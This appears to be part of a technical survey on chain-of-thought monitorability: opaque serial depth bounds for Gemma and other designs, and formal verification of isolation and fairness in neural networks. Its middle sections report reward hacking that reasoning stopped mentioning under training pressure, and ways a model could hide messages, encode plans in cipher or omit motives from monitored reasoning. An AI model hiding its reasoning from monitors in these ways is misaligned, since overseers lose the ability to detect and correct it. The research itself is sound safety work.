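| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 100 × log₂ 50,000 | about 1,561 bits |
| Gaussian channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 | ½ log₂(1 + 15) | 2 bits per dimension |
| Noiseless vector of 1,000 32-bit numbers | 1,000 × 32 | 32,000 bits |

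A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 15.61 bits. Ordinary prose carries less, since most token sequences are nonsense, but the architecture doesn't require ordinary prose. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 17 tokens.

A Gaussian channel adds noise with a bell-shaped distribution to each number. Its capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number, where P is the average power (the mean square) of the signal and N is that of the noise. This limit still holds after training only if the graph fixes both P and N. Suppose P/N starts at 15, which gives a limit of 2 bits per number. If nothing restrains the signal, training can make it four times as large, which multiplies P by 16, raising P/N to 240 and the limit to about 3.96 bits.

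RMSNorm broke the isolation of the two branches earlier, but it helps limit capacity when placed just before the noise. It holds the mean square of the signals at 1, as long as no adjustable scale factor follows it. The capacity limit holds after deployment only if the noise stays on and the receiver cannot predict it.

The vector of exact numbers can carry about 20 times as much information as the 100 tokens, so a channel that looks narrow on a diagram may be wide. A single 32-bit score that stands for a yes-or-no concept can carry 31 bits besides the answer, which is one reason concept bottlenecks leak. A trained network may not use all of those bits, and estimates from samples of how many it uses can be badly wrong.

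### Why a language model has to write things down

The limit of 1,561 bits holds for two separate models that exchange 100 tokens and nothing else, but not for a single language model that rereads its own text. Each of the model's attention layers also collects signals from earlier positions, which serving programs store in what is called the key-value cache. A new position therefore receives thousands of numbers from each earlier position as well as the token written there, so information can reach it without passing through the text.

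However, the cache carries information through the layers in only one direction. Layer 10 at a new position can read what reached layer 10 at earlier positions, but layer 1 cannot read what layer 40 computed. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, only the generated token carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on the limited number of serial steps a model can carry out in one pass through its layers. If a task needs a longer series of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A monitor (a person or another model) can read these for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider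 how their design decisions affect it.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next.

Counting layers would be the obvious measure, but it is unclear what counts as a layer. A normalisation step might be a layer of its own or part of another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a function down into simple operations called gates. They allow two kinds:

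- An associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one.
- A function of one number made of smooth (analytic) pieces, such as ReLU.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. A million additions side by side have a depth of 1, while a million additions that each wait for the previous one have a depth of a million. The depth of a network with weights θ is then

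Depth(f_θ) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f_θ and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights.

The size limit rules out lookup tables. A table that stored the right answer to every possible input would need few sequential steps but exponentially many gates.

Next, someone has to mark which nodes of the graph are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues always mark the model's input and final output. For a model that writes text, they use one copy of the network per new token, join the copies into a single circuit, and mark every token. Each marked node u is then a function fᵘ of the marked nodes that come just before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(fᵘ).

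The result depends heavily on which nodes are marked "interpretable", a term with no precise definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge a node. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that node alone. The other is to ask what training rewarded. If it rewarded contents that imitate human writing or look good to human readers, those contents should mean roughly what they appear to mean. This second argument weakens as developers do more training that rewards only correct answers.

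### Calculating an upper bound

Any correct circuit for a large network gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, though finding the shallowest circuit is infeasible in practice. The network's own computation graph is close to a correct circuit. The algorithm starts at an interpretable node and works backwards through this graph. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the greatest depth among the operations that feed it, and it stops when it reaches another interpretable node.

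A gate takes at most two numbers, so an operation that combines more must be converted into several gates. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the additions can form a tree in which the first round adds pairs of numbers, the second adds pairs of the results, and so on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output.

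| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (1 input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (4 inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (4 inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so they count once. The calculation doesn't use the weight values, so the bound of 9 holds before, during and after training.

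The bound can be far too high. This network takes one number and returns one number, and a ReLU network of that kind always computes a piecewise linear function. The rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is at most 1. This error is safe, like a taint check's false alarms, because the algorithm never understates how much hidden computation is possible.

### Bounds for Gemma 3

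Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, first by hand and then with a program that reads the model's code. T is the length of the text in tokens, and the last two columns use the longest text that each model accepts.

| Model | Formula, by hand | Bound, by hand | Bound, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
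| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length has an even smaller effect, adding 20 steps to the largest model's depth.

The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it follows the code literally. If the code multiplies six pairs of numbers, adds the products and then adds an offset, the program counts five steps. A person would notice that the offset can be included in the sum as a seventh term, and would count four. The hand calculation can take several hours for a new architecture and is easier to get wrong. The program takes seconds and needs only the architecture, so a designer can run it before training starts.

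As a test, they ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for each token. The model's bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12B Gemma model. This suggests that mixture-of-experts models have less depth than ordinary ones of similar cost, though the two models also differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts figure is for a text of only 512 tokens, but by the hand formula, a text that short would lower the Gemma bound by only 128 steps.

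It is hard to know what a bound of 4,490 steps rules out, so such bounds are more useful for comparing designs. Most of the steps are stages in long sums, and multiplying a 1,000-number vector by a matrix takes 11. Under widely held conjectures, some problems that computers can solve efficiently have no low-depth circuits, including one general form of planning. Those results describe what happens as problems grow, and they don't identify which plans a particular Gemma model could produce without writing out intermediate steps.

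### Transformers, recurrent networks and latent reasoning

Designs differ most in how their depth grows. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D the number of signals at each position, T the length of the text and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | What passes between steps | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | Tokens | L(log T + log D) |
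| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each position to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | The last layer's signals, fed back to the first layer | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent memory of hidden signals | Stored signals, from one query to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, each position passes a hidden state to the next, so an unreadable path can run the whole length of the text. Doubling a long text roughly doubles the depth of that path, whereas in a transformer it adds one step per layer. Latent reasoning replaces the written chain of thought with hidden signals. If nobody can read those signals, a thousand steps of latent reasoning create an unreadable path a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

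Recurrence doesn't always add this much depth, because the definition uses the shallowest circuit and not the order in which the program happens to run. Suppose the hidden state follows the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ don't depend on the state. Two steps then combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

Pairs of steps can therefore merge in a tree, so 65,536 steps need only 16 rounds of merging. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a parallel form with only logarithmic overhead. Mamba's depth is moderately higher than a transformer's, even when a server runs it one position at a time.

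Looped transformers lie between the written and latent designs. They pass signals through the same layers several times before writing each token. Looping the whole network k times multiplies the depth by k. If the loops also share one key-value cache, results from late loops can reach early loops at later positions, and the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Nodes rooted in natural language

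Sheffield and colleagues, who did this work at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, replace the open question of which nodes are interpretable with conditions that someone can check before training. A node is *rooted in natural language* if it meets all of these:

- **Initialisation.** Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, taught the model to produce material at this node that people can understand. Text, code and images all qualify.
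- **No expansion of the output space.** The node outputs only tokens that got their meaning from pre-training. Invented tokens, blends of several tokens and raw hidden signals all fail this condition.
- **No change in the type of data.** Nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. A model that turned its hidden signals into long passages of text and back again would fail, even though the passages consist of words.

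They also note that, under these conditions, no gradient may pass backwards through the node from later computation. In ordinary language models, the random choice of each token already blocks gradients. Without that barrier, training could adjust a token's representation in tiny steps towards whatever helps the next layer, regardless of what it means to a reader.

The resulting measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated" depth. It is the length of the longest path that avoids all such nodes, in a circuit of at most 10²⁶ gates. Each gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with L layers, D signals per position and a text of T tokens, NLS depth is roughly

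L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

For a model with 50 layers, 4,096 signals and 65,536 tokens, this gives a depth of 50 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,050. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes out its chain of thought with a depth above 17,000. If the 50-layer model did a thousand steps of latent reasoning instead, its depth would be about 4 million.

Ordinary post-training cannot change this number. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and training on another model's outputs both change the weights but not the graph, and the upper bound does not depend on the weights. The marks on the nodes also stay the same, because they depend on how pre-training initialised the tokens, which tokens the model may output and whether anyone has repurposed those tokens. Sheffield and colleagues explicitly still count a node as rooted in natural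 language even if training punishes long reasoning or makes it illegible. To change the number, a developer would have to change the design, for example by adding loops or feeding hidden signals back.

This stability comes partly from proof and partly from definition. The depth between two marked nodes is guaranteed for all weights. The claim that a marked node is readable is a functional one, but the conditions base it on the model's origins instead of its present behaviour. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the measure therefore ignores some post-training decisions that can make a model's written reasoning much easier or harder to interpret. They recommend using it alongside direct tests of whether a monitor can follow the reasoning.

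A shallow model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one might learn skills it couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its text, so the researchers want developers to disclose such training. Their measure can also overestimate depth. It gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of a few long sequences of operations that take very little compute, which they regard as a flaw in their definition.

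They considered dropping the conditions on training and requiring only that few bits pass through each bottleneck. That rule would be easier to state formally, but a model that reasons in invented tokens would satisfy it, since those tokens carry no more bits than words do. The rule would also need a special case for the key-value cache. A tight limit might encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into its few tokens, though they are unsure how much weight to give that argument.

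### The same bounds with unreadable text

Neither kind of limit protects meaning, as a small example shows. Suppose a planner network outputs 100 tokens at once, and a separate executor network reads only those tokens. The planner's last layer and the executor's first layer each have one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose we then shuffle the planner's rows so that it outputs "garden" where it used to output "delete", and so on for every word, and shuffle the executor's rows in the same way.

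The executor receives the same internal signals as before and behaves the same way. The graph and the depth are unchanged, and the channel still carries at most 1,561 bits. Only a human reader notices a difference, because the plan is now in cipher. Shuffling the rows by hand to create this cipher would break the condition about types of data, but if ordinary reinforcement learning drifted towards the same weights, the tokens would still count as rooted in natural language.

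Training is unlikely to teach a model by accident to hide its reasoning undetectably in text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor. They also cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide a computation in text undetectably, and they expect that enough deliberate training would teach a model to do it.

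A model can also leave something out without using any code. The depth argument applies to long computations, and a motive may need very little computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about the steps a model took from questions about why it gave a certain answer. A model might need to write out a page of arithmetic to solve a problem but not need to write that a hint in the prompt decided which answer it preferred.

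### Evidence on readability through training

Dragan and Popa (2026) present Google's approach to safety and security for its model Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evidence on what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing training run and tracked reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

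| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model hacked more while its reasoning mentioned hacking less, so someone who only counted those mentions would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

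The 61% figure counts vocabulary, so it exaggerates how much a monitor would have lost. At the end of the run, the reasoning still revealed 63.6% of the hacks. This was also one small run that Google did not use for any production model. It still clearly shows that training can damage readability without changing the architecture. Opaque serial depth would have been the same at the start and the end.

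OpenAI has accidentally graded written reasoning, apparently with less damage. It investigated these cases and presented evidence that the grading had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. The effect of such grading probably depends on what the grader rewards and for how long.

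Readability can decline for other reasons. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies rewards that don't match what the designers want, and it lists other possible causes: pressure from a monitor during training, accidental grading, latent reasoning, and the use of one model to produce both the reasoning and the graded answer. Of all these causes, only latent reasoning would raise the opaque serial depth.

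OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at training more broadly, using two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and controllability, which is how far a model can change what its reasoning shows when asked. Performance without written reasoning improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity after pre-training. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and a model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

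Perplexity matters to the depth argument because it can fall while the computation graph stays the same. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A depth bound limits the number of steps, but better training fits more useful work within that limit. Some researchers deliberately train a model to fold several written steps into one pass, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this leaves NLS depth unchanged.

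The evidence on controllability is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability in leading models. Cheng later noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning, which nobody had known because the benchmark came out after the model. Greater control may not make every model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used.

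OpenAI's Astra shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe the model reasons less in visible text than earlier models did. According to Sheffield and colleagues, press reports suggest that Astra may be a looped transformer, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could plausibly be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the drop in visible reasoning, but the cause remains unclear. A published depth figure would settle whether the architecture changed, but not how much of the drop came from that change.

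Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward is computed without a monitor, so the model isn't trained to produce reasoning that a monitor would score well.

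They reward mutual information, the same I(x; z) that the capacity bounds limit. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so shuffling the vocabulary of the planner and executor wouldn't change it. The improvement in their experiments must therefore come partly from starting with models that already wrote in ordinary language, since training did not particularly push them away from it.

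## Proving a property of the trained weights

Some designers leave the connections between two parts in place and train the network to make little use of them. One way is to add a penalty, so that training minimises

L + λ Σ |w|, summed over the weights w that cross the boundary,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-weights shrink, but the computation graph still has a path from one part to the other, so no all-weights guarantee is available. Evidence of isolation then has to come from the finished weights, and looking at each weight separately can be misleading.

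Take a network in which part A receives a, part B receives b, and A's output is

y = 100 ReLU(a + 0.02b), with a between 0 and 1 and b between −1 and 1.

If a = 0.5, the output is 52 when b = 1 and 48 when b = −1. B's input can change A's output by 4, although the cross-weight is only 0.02, because a later weight multiplies its effect by 100. A designer who treated cross-weights below 0.05 as zero would have wrongly called this network isolated.

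### One query on two copies

Exact non-interference fails for this network, so the designer has to choose how much influence to tolerate. With a tolerance of ε, approximate isolation means that

|N(a, b) − N(a, b′)| ≤ ε for every a, b and b′ in the stated ranges.

This property compares two runs that share the same a, whereas most verification tools check properties of a single run of one network. *CertiFair* (2022) therefore treats two identical, unconnected copies of a network as one larger network, with an extra layer that compares their outputs. ReLUs can do this comparison exactly, because the difference d between the outputs satisfies |d| = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d).

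To check approximate isolation, the verifier feeds a to both copies, feeds b to one and b′ to the other, and searches for values of a, b and b′ that make the outputs differ by more than ε. If it finds some, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network twice. If it proves that none exist, isolation up to ε holds for those weights and input ranges.

Merging the copies into one network makes verification harder because, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, it prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. VNN-LIB is the standard language for such queries, and its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output. In version 2.0, a user can declare a second network as "equal-to" the first and write conditions that relate the two. In the example, the conditions are a = a′ and y − y′ > ε. The opposite case, y′ − y > ε, needs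 no separate query because b and b′ can swap places. Version 2.0 also allows conditions on hidden layers, which a designer needs if the boundary lies inside the network.

The tolerance ε limits how far b can move the output, but not how much the output reveals about b. When a is at least 0.02, an observer who knows a can recover b exactly, since b = (y/100 − a)/0.02. Even if b moved the output by only 0.004, the observer could still recover it by reading enough decimal places.

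Rounding y turns the tolerance into a limit on how much information it can carry about B's input. Suppose the network rounds y to the nearest 10 before anyone sees it. For a fixed a, the possible values of y span at most 4, so they cross at most one rounding boundary. B's input can then produce at most two different results, so the result reveals at most one bit about it.

### Keeping track of the shared input

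Interval analysis is the simplest way to bound a network's output. It replaces each number with a range and computes the range after each operation. In the example, a + 0.02b lies between −0.02 and 1.02, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.02 and y lies between 0 and 102. The second copy has the same range, so the two outputs differ by at most 102.

This bound is true but useless, since it is as large as the output's whole range. It includes the case where a is 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, which the query rules out.

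A relational analysis keeps track of what the copies share. One kind uses zonotopes, which express each number as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two numbers that each range from 0 to 2:

x₁ = 1 − ½e₁ − ½e₃, x₂ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂.

The ranges alone allow x₁ + x₂ to be anything from 0 to 4. The zonotope narrows this to between 1 and 3, because the shared unknown e₁ cancels and leaves 2 + ½e₂ − ½e₃.

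The shared input a cancels in the same way when we subtract one copy from the other. Before the ReLU, the difference is

(a + 0.02b) − (a + 0.02b′) = 0.02(b − b′),

which is at most 0.04 in size. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference after it is also at most 0.04. Multiplying by 100 gives 4, the true maximum.

Larger networks need a general way to carry such relations through many ReLUs. Bound propagation does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

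αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Both lines are linear in z, so the verifier can write the bounds for each copy as formulas in a, b and b′ and subtract them. The result depends heavily on α. In the example, α = 0 gives a bound of 102, no better than interval analysis, while α = 1 gives about 5.92. The best choice, α ≈ 0.98, gives about 5.88.

A widely used verifier called α,β-CROWN uses gradients to search for good values of α. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the verifier combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases, discards those it can already prove and splits the rest again.

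The example needs only one split, at a = 0.02. Above that value, a + 0.02b can't be negative, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and y − y′ = 2(b − b′), which is at most 4. Below it, both outputs lie between 0 and 4, so they again differ by at most 4.

| Method | Proven limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Intervals, copies treated separately | 102 |
| Intervals, with a split into 10 equal ranges | 14 |
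| Intervals, with a split into 100 equal ranges | 5 |
| Linear bounds, no split | about 5.88 |
| Linear bounds, one split at a = 0.02 | 4 |
| Tracking the difference directly | 4 |

Splitting also helps intervals, but slowly, because the two copies can still take different values of a within each range. Getting down to 4.1 takes 1,000 ranges. With ten shared inputs, splitting each into 100 ranges would create 100¹⁰ cases, so a verifier for larger networks has to keep track of the relations and choose its splits carefully.

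### Complete methods and their cost

All the methods in the table are sound, but some of them can't prove every true statement. For example, if the designer sets ε = 4, the property is true, but linear bounds without a split can't prove it. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, always gives sound bounds and is complete for ReLU networks, according to its description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

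Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two states, active (it passes its input on) and inactive (it returns zero). Once every ReLU's state is known, the network is linear, and finding its largest output is a linear programming problem.

A mixed-integer solver searches through these states. It represents a ReLU with input z and output h by four inequalities and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

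h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. The two copies in the example have one ReLU each, so there are four combinations of states. The largest value of y − y′ is 4 when both ReLUs are active or only the first is, and 0 in the other two cases, so the solver proves the limit of 4 exactly.

Tighter bounds l and u reduce the work. If a neuron's input can never be negative, the solver doesn't need a switch for it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, a tool that first tries to prove a property with zonotopes. If that fails, RefineZono can pass the bounds it has found to a mixed-integer solver, which makes the method complete.

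The number of cases can still grow exponentially. With 20 undecided ReLUs in each copy, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. A good verifier rules out most of them in large groups, but no known method does so for every network.

Logic puzzles show why. In one type, called 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables, and someone has to find values that satisfy every clause. A ReLU network can represent such a puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes

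1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 0 if the clause fails and 1 otherwise. Extra neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can report all its clauses as satisfied would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is also NP-complete, and anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is why Wurm's result for non-interference is co-NP-completeness. These results concern the worst case, and many trained networks are much easier to verify.

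### Decisions that do not depend on a protected attribute

Fairness researchers have checked a form of non-interference on real trained networks. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, test whether a classifier's decision can change when only a protected attribute, such as gender or race, changes. They require that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x and x′ that differ only in the protected attribute.

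This is non-interference, with the protected attribute as the secret input and everything else as the public input. It covers only the decision, so the attribute may change the underlying score as long as the score stays on the same side of the threshold. It also lets the network use public inputs closely linked to the attribute, such as a postcode.

FairQuant analyses a region of inputs twice, once for each value of the attribute, and bounds the score each time. If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, every decision in that region is independent of the attribute. If they lie on opposite sides, every decision depends on it. Otherwise FairQuant splits the region in two along the input that seems to influence the score most, and repeats the analysis on each half.

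Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for hiring. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender, and experience from 0 to 5 years, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. On the first pass, the network's output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both ranges include the threshold of zero, so FairQuant can't determine from them whether gender changes the decision.

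It then splits by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges are entirely positive, which proves that 12 of the 30 pairs get equal treatment. A further split proves the same for a score of 3, bringing the total to 18 pairs, or 60%. Direct calculation shows that the true figure is 24 pairs, or 80%. In one of the other six pairs, both applicants have an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, but the network accepts the woman, with an output of 0.12, and rejects the man, with −0.48.

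Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on 32 trained networks, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons in the largest | Inputs | Share of input space proved independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 300 | 16 | 84% to 96% |
| German credit risk, age | 5 | 124 | 20 | 33% to 99.8% |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 200 | 13 | 19% to 91% |
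| Compas reoffending risk, race | 7 | 10,000 | 6 | 97% to 98% |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so it did not prove any of them independent of the attribute over the whole input space. This fits Wurm's argument that a trained network will nearly always have learned some dependence on a secret in its input. The useful result is therefore the share of the input space that FairQuant proved independent. That share is a true lower bound, but it is calculated as if every combination of inputs were equally likely. If most of a bank's customers fall in the unproven part, many of its decisions could still depend on age.

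FairQuant took 101 seconds on the network with 10,000 neurons and decided every part of its input space. It found 97.59% independent and 2.40% dependent, with rounding accounting for the rest. The lowest share, 19%, came from an income network with only 128 neurons. The number of inputs and what the network has learned probably matter more here than its size.

FairQuant improves greatly on earlier work. *Fairify* (Biswas 2022) also divided the input space into regions, but it simplified the network for each region and passed the result to a logic solver. When Kim and colleagues reran Fairify on the same 32 networks, it certified less than 1% of the input space for 22 of them. They also ran α,β-CROWN on networks that each merged two copies of the original. It found counterexamples in seconds and then stopped, because a single counterexample settles a yes-or-no query.

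*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that a failed proof does not make the network any fairer. To make it fairer, developers can train it with a penalty for treating similar people differently, which *CertiFair* derives from its pair of network copies. They then have to verify the new weights.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best evidence of how well general tools work. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on the same set of problems. Each problem gave the tool a network, a property and a time limit for proving the property or finding a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 problems, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

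| Type of network | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

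The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its verification problems cover only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. Many neurons keep the same state throughout such a small region, which makes verification easier. A query about isolation usually covers every value that B's input can take, so it is closer to the control certificates, which must hold for every possible state of the system. The control networks have only two to six inputs.

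Branching makes a large difference on some problems and almost none on others. A tool called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN and four other tools proved all 139. But on a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

Some modest networks are still hard to verify. One set of 60 problems, which deliberately includes difficult cases, uses image classifiers whose training was meant to make them robust and easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them. In an earlier run on 60,000 problems with the same classifiers, it failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

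Queries about two runs are still new to the competition. Every benchmark in the main track also came in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and most tools could read most of those files. Two extra sets, available only in the new format, relate pairs of ACAS Xu runs or networks. On the first, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples, PyRAT solved 40, and two other tools solved 38 and 32. Four tools solved all 50 problems in the second set, which tests monotonicity, but every answer was a counterexample, so the results show little about how well these tools can prove a property of two runs.

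The tools also made mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts mix false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, but only a false proof could lead someone to certify a network that leaks. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which would not have made a bad network look safe. SobolBox samples a network's outputs instead of bounding them, and its developer states that its proofs are not sound.

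The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems help with this. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, and four tools got all 100 right. The other, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result was on this set.

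Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. Nobody would need to trust how a verifier was written if it produced a proof that a much simpler program could check, and Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition. (Even a correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not cover the program that someone deploys, which rounds its numbers.)

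### Transformers

Transformers account for 77 of the 209 main-track problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve. They are harder because attention multiplies two uncertain quantities. In an ordinary layer, one factor in every product is a known trained weight, but an attention score is a sum of products qk in which both q and k depend on the input.

Suppose q lies between q₋ and q₊, and k between k₋ and k₊. Since q − q₋ and k₊ − k can't be negative, neither can their product, and rearranging it gives a linear upper bound:

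qk ≤ k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊.

The same argument with the other two ends gives a second bound:

qk ≤ k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋.

If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the two upper bounds on their product are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. A verifier that always uses the same bound will therefore be far off for some inputs, and the errors build up through the layers.

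Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two bounds. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so they can apply existing methods for bounding ReLUs. They tested this on 140 problems for each of 10 small transformers that judge the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT. It gave tighter results than the previous best method on most of the 1,400 problems but ran somewhat slower. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

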